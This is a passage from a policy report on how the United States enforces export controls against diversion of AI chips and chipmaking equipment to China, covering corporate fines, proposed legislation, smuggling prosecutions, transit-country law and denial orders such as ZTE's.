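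In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy and to settle with BIS. The criminal penalties were a fine of about $72.5 million and forfeiture of $45.3 million, nearly $118 million in total. BIS set a civil fine of a little over $95 million. Together these came to about $213 million, but the agencies credited an amount equal to the criminal fine, so Cadence owed about $140.6 million, roughly three times the value of the goods. Cadence also agreed to three years of probation.

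Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, settled with BIS in February 2026 for $252 million. It had supplied SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, with about $126 million of ion implanters in 2021 and 2022. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. BIS had told Applied in September 2020 that some sales to SMIC now needed a licence, and added SMIC to the Entity List three months later. According to Kharon (2026), a sanctions-research company, Applied worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, so it began building the machines partly in the United States and finishing them at its South Korean subsidiary.

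Applied had reasoned that a machine "substantially transformed" in South Korea was no longer American under the EAR. That test comes from customs law, and BIS replied that it "does not appear anywhere in the EAR", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. The settlement requires annual audits for 2026 and 2027, and further training, which Applied must certify.

Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer whom Kharon interviewed, thought the size of Applied's fine reflected a lack of mitigation and officials' belief that big companies ignore small fines. The fine still equaled only about three days of Applied's revenue. Kharon calls it BIS's second-largest penalty, after Seagate's, though that ranking leaves out the $1 billion that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay in 2018 to escape a denial order.

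| Company | Goods and buyer | Value of goods | Years | Amount paid or due | Amount as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Hard disk drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | 2020–21 | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools for a military university | $45 million | 2015–21 | $140.6 million, including criminal penalties | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | $126 million | 2021–22 | $252 million | 2.0 |

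Three cases are too few to show a trend from lenient to harsh in these multiples, and the facts differ: Cadence admitted a crime, and Seagate's sales were so large that the maximum fine would have been many times its profit. But the Applied case showed that BIS will use its full power to fine even a company that did not disguise its goods and had lawyers and a legal argument for its conduct.

None of the three cases involved AI chips. Cadence's tools and Applied's machines help Chinese companies make their own chips, which is a related concern but not diversion of Nvidia's products. In February 2026 David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, listed recent successes that included fines on Cadence and Applied and indictments for AI chip smuggling (The Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, 2026). It makes sense to fine the companies and indict the smugglers, because a fine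 is most useful against an established company that has money and wants to stay in business. TSMC could yet face the largest fine connected with AI chips, which Reuters reported in 2025 might exceed $1 billion.

### Exyte and Bosch

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million in January 2026 over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with SMIC. The goods were EAR99, the catch-all class for items that are subject to the EAR but not individually listed. Most EAR99 goods can go almost anywhere without a licence, but not to SMIC. BIS accepted that the subsidiary "did not appreciate" that the rules covered goods which distributors in China supplied to a customer there. Fisher-Owens pointed out that German export law doesn't apply abroad in the same way, so a German manager might not think of such a sale as regulated.

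BIS fined Exyte even though the company had reported itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concludes that disclosure will not spare a company a fine if the case involves a major policy concern, such as semiconductors or the Entity List, particularly if the company's compliance programme was weak. In *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026), Arnold & Porter also sees a strict approach to anything connected with Chinese chipmaking, but still advises companies to consider disclosing violations.

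In the summer of 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute Bosch, the German engineering group, for alleged export violations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), this was the first such decision by the department's National Security Division under a March 2026 policy that rewards companies for reporting their own violations. BIS pursued a parallel civil case. The law firm credits prompt disclosure and cooperation for the outcome, and warns other foreign manufacturers that the foreign direct product rule may cover their goods too. Neither German case was about AI chips.

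If an exporter finds it has sold servers to a smuggler's shell company, disclosing the sale greatly improves its chances of avoiding prosecution and halves the base for a fine, but probably won't eliminate the fine. Troutman Pepper Locke worries that if BIS punishes disclosures more harshly, some companies will fix the problem without reporting it. BIS would then lose information it badly needs, since so much of the chip trade takes place outside the United States.

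### The proposal to raise the maximum

Representatives Keith Self and Michael McCaul introduced a bill in October 2025 to raise the maximum civil fine. The bill, *H.R. 5853* (2025), is only a few lines long. It would replace the Act's $300,000 with $1.2 million, and twice the value of the transaction with four times:

**proposed maximum per violation = the greater of $1.2 million and 4 × V**

The higher limits would apply only to violations committed after the bill became law, so they could not increase the penalties for smuggling that has already happened.

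Larger fines have support in both parties. In December 2024 the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called for them after studying how American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. They thought BIS relied too much on companies to police themselves. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 5853 by 44 votes to none. Senator John Kennedy introduced a companion bill on 24 June, which went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (*A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2026).

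A proposal to raise the maximum fine was still pending in September 2026, when CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) appeared. If Congress does not enact the increase, on its own or as part of a larger bill, before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The RiCloud lease gives a realistic size for an example. Imagine that a distributor sends a $120 million order of Nvidia servers to Malaysia without the licence it needs. Counted as one violation, the maximum is:

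- under present law, 2 × $120 million = **$240 million**
- under the bill, 4 × $120 million = **$480 million**

The fixed sums are irrelevant at this scale. Splitting the $120 million order into ten shipments of $12 million would not lower the distributor's maximum fine either, because ten fines of up to $24 million also total $240 million. If BIS added a charge for false statements about the same servers, the theoretical total could be higher. Some enforcement cases do involve orders this large. Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged three people in 2026 over a plan to buy more than 1,000 servers for over $170 million.

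Few companies would pay the full amount. The guidelines give these upper limits for the base penalty on the $120 million order:

| Type of case | Present law | Under the bill, with the same guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $60 million | $60 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $120 million | $120 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $120 million | $240 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $240 million | $480 million |

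The first two rows stay the same because BIS bases the penalty in ordinary cases on the value of the goods, not on the legal maximum. The bill would therefore mostly affect companies that BIS considers reckless or worse. It would have allowed BIS to fine Applied Materials $504 million. Its effect on Seagate is less clear, because Seagate paid a small fraction of what the law already permitted, but a higher maximum would give BIS more leverage in any negotiation.

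The present maximum fine is already large compared with what a server reseller can earn. If a reseller makes a 10 percent margin on a $120 million order, its profit is $12 million and the maximum fine is $240 million, or 20 times the profit. Doubling the maximum may matter less than whether the reseller expects to be caught.

### Honest mistakes and shrinking guidance

The main objection to higher fines is that they can fall on companies that broke the rules by accident. The government can impose a civil fine without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules, and these rules are unusually hard to follow. Since November 2026 a distributor has needed a licence for a sale to a Malaysian company that it might have supplied without one in October. Under the bill, a distributor that missed the change could be fined up to four times the value of the sale.

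The objection is stronger because exporters seem to be getting less help from the government. CSIS, the Washington think tank, reported in September that fines were rising while official training and outreach had slowed. Newsroom America's brief summary of that work put the increase at three times recent averages, though a single settlement like Applied's can cause a rise that large. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

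Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) agrees about engagement and adds that licensing has slowed. Official figures show little change in licensing speed in 2025. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application, up from 60 the year before, despite a 43-day shutdown. That average covers some 30,500 applications and can hide long waits for difficult ones, including those for advanced chips bound for Asia. Still, there is a stronger case that guidance has declined than that licensing has slowed in general.

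Supporters of higher fines can reply that BIS already separates mistakes from misconduct. Its guidelines make this distinction, and BIS has applied it in some cases. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, sent wafers worth $17.1 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It knew that such shipments needed a licence, but a data-entry error had kept the recipient out of its screening system. BIS fined it $500,000 in 2024, about 3 percent of the wafers' value. Officials said that disclosure and "extensive cooperation" had significantly reduced the fine, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*.

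Coastal's case is harder to reconcile with that reply. A senior executive told BIS that the company had not known its brushes needed a licence for SMIC. BIS still fined it more than four times the brushes' value, although the base penalty in an ordinary case can't exceed that value. It must have regarded the case as egregious or raised the figure steeply for other reasons. Coastal had no formal compliance procedures and BIS contacted it first, whereas GlobalFoundries had a screening system and came forward itself. BIS seems to give more credit for preparation and disclosure than for not knowing the rules. That favours large companies that can afford a compliance department, although suspending the fine eased the burden on Coastal.

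There is a decent argument for not reducing fines much when a seller didn't know the rules. If ignorance earned a big discount, chip resellers would have a reason to stay ignorant, and smugglers' shell companies would find plenty of sellers who had never read the rules. But this approach works only if a small company can learn the rules at a reasonable cost, which is harder when officials do less to explain them than they used to.

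Honest exporters are protected by the guidelines rather than by H.R. 5853 itself, and BIS can rewrite the guidelines, as it did in 2024 when it removed the caps for ordinary cases. Congress could reserve the fourfold maximum for knowing violations and keep the present maximum for the rest, but the bill doesn't distinguish between them. On the day it approved the higher fines, the House committee also voted 39–5 for a separate bill to help companies comply, the *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* (2026). The two bills are not linked, so Congress could raise the fines without passing the compliance bill.

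## Criminal prosecution in the United States and in transit countries

Against smugglers the government relies mostly on criminal charges, which can put people in prison and take away their money and goods.

### When a violation becomes a crime

ECRA makes a violation criminal only if it is wilful. US courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant had read the EAR or could name the licence requirement. The Supreme Court took this view in 1998 in a case about unlicensed gun sales, and lower courts have applied it to exports. A company that sincerely believed its shipment was legal therefore has a defence to a criminal charge, but it may still face a very large fine, as Applied Materials did.

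Defendants rarely put in writing that they know they are breaking the law, so prosecutors rely heavily on evidence of concealment. Someone who removes Nvidia's labels from a crate and calls the contents "adapters" will have difficulty convincing a jury that they thought the shipment was lawful.

The maximum for each wilful violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS. Prosecutors usually add other charges:

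| Charge | What it covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful violation of ECRA, or conspiracy to commit one | Exporting, re-exporting or transferring goods while knowing that this is unlawful | 20 years |
| Smuggling | Sending goods out of the United States illegally, or buying or handling them for that purpose | 10 years |
| Money laundering | Disguising the proceeds of a crime, or moving money across the US border to promote one | 20 years |
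| General conspiracy | Agreeing to commit a federal crime or defraud the United States, and taking a step towards it | 5 years |
| False statement | Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something that matters | 5 years |

Conspiracy and money laundering charges let prosecutors reach people who never shipped anything. Conspirators can be convicted even if agents stop the cargo at the airport. A buyer in Shenzhen who wires money to Texas to pay for smuggled chips can be guilty of money laundering even if the money was earned legally, because the payment promotes the smuggling.

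Few defendants are likely to get close to the maximum sentence. The federal sentencing guidelines start at about five to six and a half years in prison for a first offender who evades a national-security control. Judges must consider the guidelines but can depart from them, and a guilty plea normally lowers the range.

### Forfeiture

A convicted smuggler can also forfeit the goods, property used to commit the crime and the proceeds. Unlike the Act's fine, which is capped, forfeiture grows with the size of the deal. Cadence had to forfeit roughly the full amount its customer had paid, not just its profit.

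Suppose a broker buys servers for $100 million and sells them to a company in Shenzhen for $110 million, in one wilful violation. The maximum fine under ECRA is $1 million. A general federal law instead allows a fine of up to twice the gain, which would be $20 million if the court treats the broker's $10 million margin as the gain. Forfeiture calculated as it was for Cadence would be $110 million.

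To collect a forfeiture, the government still has to find the money. Since a 2017 Supreme Court ruling, some courts have also held that conspirators forfeit only what they personally received, so a fixer who worked for a commission might not owe the value of the whole deal. Seizing the chips before they leave the country is more reliable, and agents can do that without waiting for a conviction.

### The 2025 cases

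In August 2025, US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in California. Prosecutors alleged that they had exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China through a company called ALX Solutions between October 2022 and July 2025. Tom's Hardware quotes the allegation that they acted "knowingly and willfully", as the crime requires. The Department of Justice said the pair's phones contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

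Three months later, the Department of Justice charged four people in the Florida case of the 400 A100s, each with export evasion, smuggling and money laundering. Their company, Janford Realtor, presented itself as an estate agency but had never taken part in a property deal, according to the authorities. Fortune (2025) reported that the A100s left in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the payments from China at $3.89 million.

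In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in Operation Gatekeeper, the largest case of that year. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips and received over $50 million from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

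The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu's first order was for 60 circuit boards carrying H100s, at $10.8 million, and he told the server maker Lenovo that the customer was in the United States. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and then Hong Kong on behalf of a company in Shenzhen. Hsu's second order was for 300 boards at $55.6 million, and he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the first batch of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

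After this the group allegedly moved its operation to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong, who ran a small IT company, had workers there cover Nvidia's name with labels for a fictitious brand, "SANDKYAN". The goods then went to Canada, probably on their way to China. In May, BIS quietly removed a batch of chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers thought thieves had taken it and paid a $1 million ransom to an undercover BIS agent. Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly organised the team that inspected the chips before the payment. Agents detained the chips again when three lorries came to collect them.

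Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) charges Gong under the general conspiracy and smuggling laws, while Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries a higher maximum penalty.

President Trump complicated the Operation Gatekeeper prosecution on the day the government announced it, by saying that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The change of policy doesn't make earlier unlicensed exports legal, and H200s still need a licence, but it is awkward for prosecutors to tell a jury that chips are too dangerous for China when the president has agreed to sell them there. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House communications about the new policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that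 the judge had indicated that refusal would justify dismissing the case. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he then withdrew the demand and delayed the trial.

### Super Micro

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, the Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Each faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, one of conspiring to smuggle and one of conspiring to defraud the United States.

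The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the March announcement put a specific value only on those sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million. The $2.5 billion figure is nonetheless often used for the amount smuggled.

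Prosecutors say the group also set out thousands of non-working replicas to convince inspectors that the servers were still in the buyer's warehouses. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

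Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is a fugitive.

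On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the group acted partly for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China.

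According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors say Liaw kept working with Shao after Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. He allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If prosecutors have that message, it is strong evidence of wilfulness.

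Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Megaspeed. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals", and Megaspeed says its business is lawful (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). The new indictment makes it harder to treat Megaspeed's missing chips as only a stocktaking problem, but it doesn't establish what happened to them.

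### The October 2026 arrest

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on a three-count indictment that includes conspiracy to violate ECRA. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) says he used false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million of servers to China. Dennis names the company as Earthmade Computer, describes a route from Los Angeles through Kuala Lumpur, and reports $176 million in wire payments. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which would make this case unusually serious if proven.

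| Case | Value | Admitted in a guilty plea | Still to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | – | Geng and Yang's unlicensed exports |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | – | The shipments and laundering charged against the four |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million, including failed exports | Smuggling and unlawful export by Hsu and Hao Global | Gong's and Yuan's parts |
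| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Sun's part in four conspiracies | The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than $300 million | – | All three counts against Lui |

### What transit countries can punish

Most of these routes cross Southeast Asia or Taiwan, where the police enforce local law, not the EAR. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who sells an H100 server to a company in Shenzhen without the required BIS licence violates the EAR. Whether the sale also breaks Malaysian law depends on Malaysia's list of controlled goods and on what the trader told the authorities.

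Singapore's list of strategic goods follows multilateral export control regimes, which don't include the US thresholds for AI chips. Its ministers have said that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it won't tolerate companies that use deception to evade them. Singapore has therefore prosecuted the deception as fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men, alleging that two had misled Dell and Super Micro about where servers would end up and that the third had given Super Micro a false end user. K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million.

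A fraud charge requires that someone was deceived. If the trader in Kuala Lumpur had bought its server second-hand from a seller who asked no questions, it might not have lied to anyone. Fraud is also harder to prove when the seller is part of the scheme, because the buyer can say that the seller knew the truth. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that insiders deceived their own company's compliance staff, so a Singaporean prosecutor could perhaps treat the company as the victim even if one of its founders was involved.

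Malaysia went further in July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit. The ministry used a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's list. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Before this, the trader in Kuala Lumpur could probably have sent its server to Shenzhen with honest customs papers and broken no Malaysian law. Now it risks prosecution at home if it doesn't notify the ministry. Malaysia still decides which permits to grant and doesn't have to refuse every shipment that the United States would.

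Taiwan has required permits for strategic high-tech goods for much longer. Under its Foreign Trade Act as of 2025, however, the prison terms applied to unauthorised exports to listed restricted areas, and China was listed only for certain goods. Other unlicensed exports mainly risked administrative fines or a suspension of trading rights. Even so, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors in Taiwan have also detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

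Local law also affects whether the United States can extradite a suspect. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that both sides treat as a serious crime, so a re-export that is legal in Malaysia could be a poor basis for an extradition request there. A fraud charge is more likely to meet this test. When the United States sought Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, from Canada, it accused her of lying to a bank about business in Iran. Canada had no matching sanctions, but in 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the alleged lie could amount to fraud there. Chang's case has a more basic obstacle, because he lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

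### Middlemen and final buyers

Prosecutors have charged 14 people in the five American cases. They allege that most of the defendants bought, relabelled, inspected, financed or shipped the goods for somebody else, and they have not charged anyone as the final user of the chips. So far, these cases support the claim that prosecution reaches middlemen but seldom the final buyer.

Investigators sometimes have some idea who the buyers are. In Operation Gatekeeper, court papers identified the buyer behind Hsu's second order as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China linked it to a larger company in Shenzhen through a website registration and a supplier's filings. But a logistics company probably wanted the chips for a customer, so Fortune Global may be just another middleman.

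Shao is the closest to an exception. Prosecutors say that his companies were a front for buyers that included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and that one of the buyers makes parts for missile and radar systems. But they have not charged the conglomerate, and Shao is believed to be in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. If he stays there, he will not stand trial, though the indictment will limit where he can travel and bank.

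Charging a final buyer is also harder than charging a broker. Prosecutors would need to prove that the buyer knew it was breaking US law, and the best evidence is often on phones and servers in China. A broker like Hsu leaves a record of false statements to American suppliers and can be arrested in the United States. He can then give evidence against others in return for a shorter sentence. Covering Katy News reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate, and Sun has made a similar promise, so prosecutors may learn more about the customers.

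Seizures can hurt a buyer even when no court can reach it. The Chinese customers in Operation Gatekeeper sent Hsu more than $50 million, and the United States seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. A buyer that paid in advance for chips that were then seized may have no practical way to recover its money, because making a claim in an American court would require it to explain what it had ordered.

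## Loss of export privileges and restricted lists

BIS can cut a company in Shenzhen off from American suppliers without arresting anyone there. It restricts the company by name, and suppliers that ignore the restriction break the law themselves. BIS has five measures of this kind. News reports tend to call them all "blacklisting", but they differ a great deal in what officials have to prove.

### Five measures

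| Measure | Legal test | Who decides | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial order | A proven or admitted violation of the EAR, or a conviction for certain crimes | BIS, after a hearing or settlement; after a conviction, at its discretion | As long as the order says; up to 10 years from a conviction | A hearing before an administrative law judge, then federal court; after a conviction, an appeal within BIS |
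| Temporary denial order | A violation is imminent or under way | BIS's head of enforcement, without hearing the target first | Up to 180 days, renewable | Appeal to an administrative law judge, who advises the head of BIS |
| Suspended denial order | Breach of a settlement's terms | BIS | A probation period set in the settlement | The company can answer BIS's accusation, but it has usually signed away its right to appeal |
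| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a foreign party is, or may become, a threat to US security or foreign policy | A committee of several departments | Indefinitely | A written request to the committee |
| Loss of a licence or trusted-buyer status | No violation needed | BIS for licences; the same committee for trusted buyers | Until BIS restores it or grants a new licence | For licences, an appeal within BIS |

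A denial order has the widest effect. BIS warns that nobody else may take part in an export transaction with the person named in the order. According to *Recent Measures Highlight Critical U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Considerations*, a briefing for Chinese companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the ban covers every American product, "no matter how simple or complex", even if the seller isn't American. A cloud company under a denial order therefore couldn't lawfully import Nvidia servers or any other American product.

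BIS can impose the order after proving a violation or as part of a settlement. ECRA also lets it bar anyone convicted of export violations, smuggling, conspiracy or false statements, among other crimes, and revoke any licence in which that person has an interest. Hsu and Sun both pleaded guilty to crimes of this kind, so BIS has grounds to bar them without bringing its own case.

BIS issues temporary denial orders in emergencies. In April 2022 it issued one against Aeroflot, the Russian airline, for flying American-made aircraft into Russia without permission, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. Renewals normally last 180 days, but BIS can extend them to a year if the violations form a pattern. An order would also suit a case where agents learn that a warehouse in Malaysia is about to send servers to China. Once the order named the warehouse's owner, a freight forwarder that helped ship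 the servers would also be committing a violation.

A suspended denial order does not restrict a company as long as it keeps to its settlement. BIS has used these orders as a threat with established companies, including Seagate, which accepted one for five years. If BIS activates a suspended order, it binds the company and its trading partners in the same way as an ordinary denial order.

The Entity List restricts a company's suppliers more than the company itself. A listed company can still sell its own goods to Americans, and a supplier can ask for a licence to supply it. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to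 remove one.

BIS used this lower standard in November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse by default. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but the restrictions apply without a trial.

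A listed company has little chance in court. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, sued after BIS listed it in 2020 over forced labour. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing in 2022, largely because Congress had exempted these decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies. Most companies have to persuade the committee to remove them instead. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare, though this probably excludes the time lawyers spend on the arguments.

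BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and this binds the holder and anyone else relying on it. Either step stops future shipments, but the buyer keeps any chips it has already lawfully received. Trusted buyers, which BIS calls validated end users, can receive approved goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres abroad through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*.

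Losing trusted status is not always a punishment. BIS (2024) removed some companies from the programme alongside Entity List changes, but in 2025 it also withdrew the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories without accusing either company of a violation. BIS later gave both companies annual licences. A data centre that lost its status for careless record-keeping could still apply for ordinary licences, whereas a denial order would leave it with almost no lawful way to buy chips.

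### ZTE

The best-known denial order was against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms networks and phones. Between 2010 and 2016, ZTE sent about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences and misled US investigators about the shipments. BIS put the company on the Entity List in March 2016, but within weeks issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep selling to it while the two sides negotiated.

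The following March, ZTE agreed to plead guilty and settle with BIS, the Justice Department and the Treasury for $1.19 billion. BIS suspended $300 million of this, so ZTE had to pay $892 million. ZTE also accepted a seven-year suspended denial order, and BIS took the company off the Entity List.

ZTE had told BIS that it would dismiss four senior employees involved in the Iranian trade and discipline 35 others by reprimanding them or cutting their bonuses. In early 2018 it admitted that it had dismissed the four but had not disciplined the rest. BIS concluded that ZTE had lied during the negotiations and afterwards. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order, which was to run until March 2025.

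American suppliers provided an estimated quarter or more of ZTE's components, including Qualcomm processors, and its phones used Google's Android software. ZTE could buy most of its other parts elsewhere, but it couldn't finish a phone or a base station without a vital chip. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

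President Trump intervened four days later. During trade talks with China, he wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and that the Commerce Department had its instructions. In June the department announced a second settlement, which was much tougher than the first:

| | First settlement, March 2017 | Second settlement, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to pay | $892 million to three departments | A further $1 billion to BIS |
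| Amount in reserve | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Oversight | A court-appointed monitor for three years, and audits | Also a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS, for ten years |
| Management | Promises to discipline staff | A new board and new senior leaders within 30 days |

BIS lifted the denial order on 13 July, after ZTE put the $400 million in escrow. In June the Senate had voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed that provision. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, much of it because of the fine.

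Greenberg Traurig's briefing, written during the ban, suggests that the United States may turn to denial orders particularly when it can't make a foreign company pay a fine. ZTE had already paid a very large fine, which had not stopped its business. The denial order did so within a month, over a breach that involved no new export. ZTE then accepted American supervision that few companies would agree to in ordinary negotiations.

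ZTE was vulnerable to a denial order because it depended on lawful American supplies. A Chinese company that already buys its chips from smugglers has less to lose. Nobody may sell it an H100 without a licence anyway, so a denial order would barely change its access to AI chips. It could still suffer if it needed other American goods, such as ordinary processors or design software. A denial order would probably hurt a Malaysian cloud company more, because its whole business may depend on buying Nvidia servers openly.

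The outcome is also evidence that a president can trade the sanction away. ZTE was still penalized heavily, but an order meant to last almost seven years was lifted after about three months, during negotiations over other matters. Unlike a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur, a company whose government will bargain for it has some reason to expect similar relief.

### Bans on future chip shipments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that a buyer caught diverting AI chips should receive no more of them. BIS can already impose such a ban through a denial order or by adding the buyer to a restricted list, but it doesn't have to. Much of the proposal's effect would come from making the ban standard, so that buyers could predict it.

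Deciding what counts as being caught is difficult. An automatic ban might have hit Megaspeed as soon as Nvidia's audit found chips missing, before Nvidia said it had located nearly all of them. Waiting for a conviction would avoid such mistakes but could leave a smuggler free to buy chips for years. The Entity List's test of "significant risk" falls between the two, allowing the government to act before it can prove a crime but giving the company little opportunity to respond.

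An automatic ban could also discourage companies from reporting diversions. Suppose a cloud company in Johor has 10,000 chips and discovers that a manager has sold 80 of them to a broker. Under the present guidelines, it can reduce any fine by telling BIS promptly. If disclosure meant losing access to all future chips, its directors would be tempted to keep quiet. The ban would work better with an exception for companies that report a diversion before the government discovers it, provided senior managers weren't involved.

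The Trump administration has also threatened penalties against entire countries. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export-control system. It also mentions Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions" for foreign companies and people who take part in evasion. A threat against Malaysia as a whole might get its government to police resellers more closely, but carrying it out would also punish Malaysian data centres that had followed the rules.

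### The Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act

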